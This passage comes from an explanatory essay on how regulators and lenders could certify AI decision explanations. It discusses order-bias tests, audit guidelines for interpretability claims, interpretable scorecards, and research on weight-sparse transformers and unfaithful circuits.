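A false explanation would have passed if it used short, familiar words. The one-in-five rule is also generous. If each explanation has a 30% chance of being readable, at least one of five will be readable 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), but a user who receives only one will usually get an unreadable one. Bena and colleagues point out that developers often generate several answers and keep the best. That justifies the rule only if the finished application does the same. In another module, which writes set-up files, one model passed a security check with only one secure file in ten.

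Tests of behaviour can nevertheless reveal something about reasons. A third module picks the most relevant security checks from a list. Bena and colleagues shuffled the list, asked again, and measured

order bias = 1 − (choices that appear in both answers) / (choices requested)

If the module picks three checks each time and only one appears in both answers, the bias is 0.67. The averages for four language models ranged from 0.52 to 0.76, so shuffling replaced more than half the choices on average. A developer could not truthfully claim that such a module chooses by relevance alone. The authority would still have to decide how much order bias to tolerate.

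A certifier who checks only a model's behaviour can still certify that €200 more income a month would have changed an applicant's result. But the certifier cannot tell her how the model got from her income to the refusal, and the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied".

### The comparison with people

Nobody can fully explain how a human loan officer reached a decision. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a post by the law firm Debevoise, argues that companies can already explain most generative AI decisions as well as people expect human decisions to be explained. They can describe the steps in the process, the design of the tool, and often the data. American credit law likewise requires lenders to give only the main reasons for a decision.

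Debevoise sees no need to hold a model's explanations to a higher standard than people's. A loan officer may not know how much her view of the economy influenced her decision, or why she doubted that an applicant's side business would keep making money. When a law firm hires a student, each interviewer may give a different reason.

That is a fair objection to anyone who demands an account of every weight, but it doesn't establish that the main factors a company reports are the true ones. The post concedes that a language model's own account of its output "almost certainly won't be accurate". Yet its closing example assumes that a CV-scoring tool can name the two factors that weighed most, which is what an examiner would need to verify.

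The comparison also leaves out a test that works much better on models than on loan officers. An examiner can give a model the same application 400 times with one fact changed, and no run will affect the next, whereas a loan officer would remember the file. Holding both to the same standard would mean giving up some of the best evidence available about the model.

### Shared standards first

Claims about internal components raise a different problem, because researchers have not agreed on what counts as good evidence for them. Lan and colleagues want the field to settle that first. They propose a public platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and gradually turn the lessons into minimum guidelines. Their early examples include these:

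| Problem | What an auditor should look for |
|---|---|
| Results come only from favourable examples | Tests on random or complete data, including the failures |
| The method would find a pattern in anything | The same method applied to random models or scrambled labels |
| The evidence is only a correlation | Interventions on the components |
| Other components compensate for an ablation | Several different ablations |
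| Learned features change between training runs | Features that reappear across several runs |

They also work through an imaginary audit. Researchers claim to have found the components that a medical model uses to recognise a possible heart attack. They take a description of chest pressure and arm pain, replace the symptoms with others, and then copy the original values of certain components back into the model. If the answer "urgent" returns, they credit those components. The auditors confirm that the altered descriptions read naturally and that the main results hold with fresh random seeds, but they also find that the study measured only the probability of "urgent".

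Suppose copying in a component raises the probability of "urgent" from 20% to 30% and of "not urgent" from 40% to 60%, because other words become less likely. The study would count this as a success, although "not urgent" is still twice as likely as "urgent". When the auditors compare the two answers directly, several supposedly important components have almost no effect or the wrong effect. They will not accept the main claim until the researchers repeat the study with a better measure.

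An experienced researcher might have spotted that mistake, but a regulator probably would not, so written guidelines would help. Lan and colleagues cite precedents in biology, medicine and software engineering. They propose guidelines that researchers can keep revising, in response to the objection that the field is too young.

A claim can pass such checks and still be false. The claim that certain neurons stored a model's knowledge of capital cities passed several sensible tests before it failed another. Lan and colleagues warn against treating their guidelines as a definitive checklist. Their platform does not yet have the users it would depend on, so a bank that needs a certificate this year can't wait for it.

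The proposal to record which assumptions each claim depends on would be useful sooner than the rest. Everyone who follows a claim would get a warning if one of its assumptions turned out to be false, and a certifier could use the record to withdraw certificates. For instance, if someone found an error in the program that translates forests into logic, every guarantee that relies on the program would need to be rechecked.

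### Choosing a simpler model

The bank could also avoid the problem by using a model that people can understand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do serious harm, and that developers should build interpretable ones from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that high-stakes decisions may never require an opaque model, and that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable alternative.

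A lender can use its own data to test whether an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Suppose an ensemble classifies 91% of past applicants correctly and a scorecard classifies 90% correctly. On 20,000 applications, the scorecard would make about 200 more mistakes, but anyone could check the reasons for its decisions. If the two were equally accurate, the ensemble would be hard to justify. However, a scorecard can't replace a large language model for reading letters or drafting recommendations.

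Landgrebe agrees that large neural networks cannot be explained, and regards most of what researchers call explanation as interpretation, which gives users only a subjective understanding. However, Landgrebe would allow such networks inside a larger system if its last steps follow explicit logic. In one example, an electricity company's software translates a customer's message into logical formulas. A theorem prover then determines whether the customer wants to cancel a contract, and fixed rules carry out the request. Messages the software cannot translate go to a person.

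A bank could use the same design by having a language model extract income and debts from an applicant's documents and a scorecard make the decision. The reasons for the decision would then be exact, given the extracted figures. The weak point is the extraction, because a refusal may be wrong if the language model misreads a salary. But the applicant can see the figure and correct it, which is much easier than finding an error inside a network.

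A lender that wants to keep an ensemble can use fewer trees, so that a program has fewer combinations of leaves to search. The cost is less averaging. If the errors of single trees have variance σ² and any two trees' errors have correlation ρ, the average of T trees has an error variance of

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/T]

With a correlation of 0.2, averaging 100 trees reduces the variance to 0.21σ², but averaging three reduces it only to 0.47σ². How many more wrong decisions result from using three trees instead of 100 depends on how many applicants are close to the cut-off.

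### Language models with few connections

Developers can make a language model itself simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code. At each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many parts.

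Researchers tested sparse models on 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could still do each one. A sparse model needed circuits about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. In one task, the model had to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the quoted text.

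Another circuit determines whether to close a single list or a nested one. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would cause errors by diluting this average, since two opening brackets make up 20% of a text of 10 tokens but only 2% of a text of 100. Long lists did cause errors in the full model, and also in ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for an explanation than a tidy diagram is.

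Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced models, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted. To avoid the extra computation, the researchers have begun to link sparse models to existing ordinary ones. In an early test, changing the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark also changed the ordinary model's output. An examiner who relied on the sparse model would have to show that it works like the ordinary one, as with any surrogate.

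A small, readable circuit can also be unfaithful. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced most of the main results, then had the search method look for a circuit that followed a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when", in places where neither word made sense. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Lan and colleagues recommend this kind of check, and the method did badly on it.

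In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged …" with a pronoun for the first person named. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that named a man and a woman. A circuit can get those right by choosing the pronoun that does not fit the second name. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. The searches differed only in their random choices, so two examiners could have certified circuits that give opposite answers on new sentences. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training.

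In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examine one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They remove the weight, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places. For one weight, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

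A rule is tested by keeping the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't. Each test measures how much of the error caused by removing the weight everywhere is avoided. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the model's prediction error by 0.010. If keeping it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If keeping it only in the other places leaves an increase of 0.008, those places recover 20%. The score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. To pass, a rule must score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of the text.

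On fresh text, rules reliably passed for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights sampled in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. An examiner could certify such a rule like any other test result, by naming the model, the texts and the threshold. But most of the nonzero weights have no rule that passes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also stress that a rule identifies when a weight matters, not what it computes.
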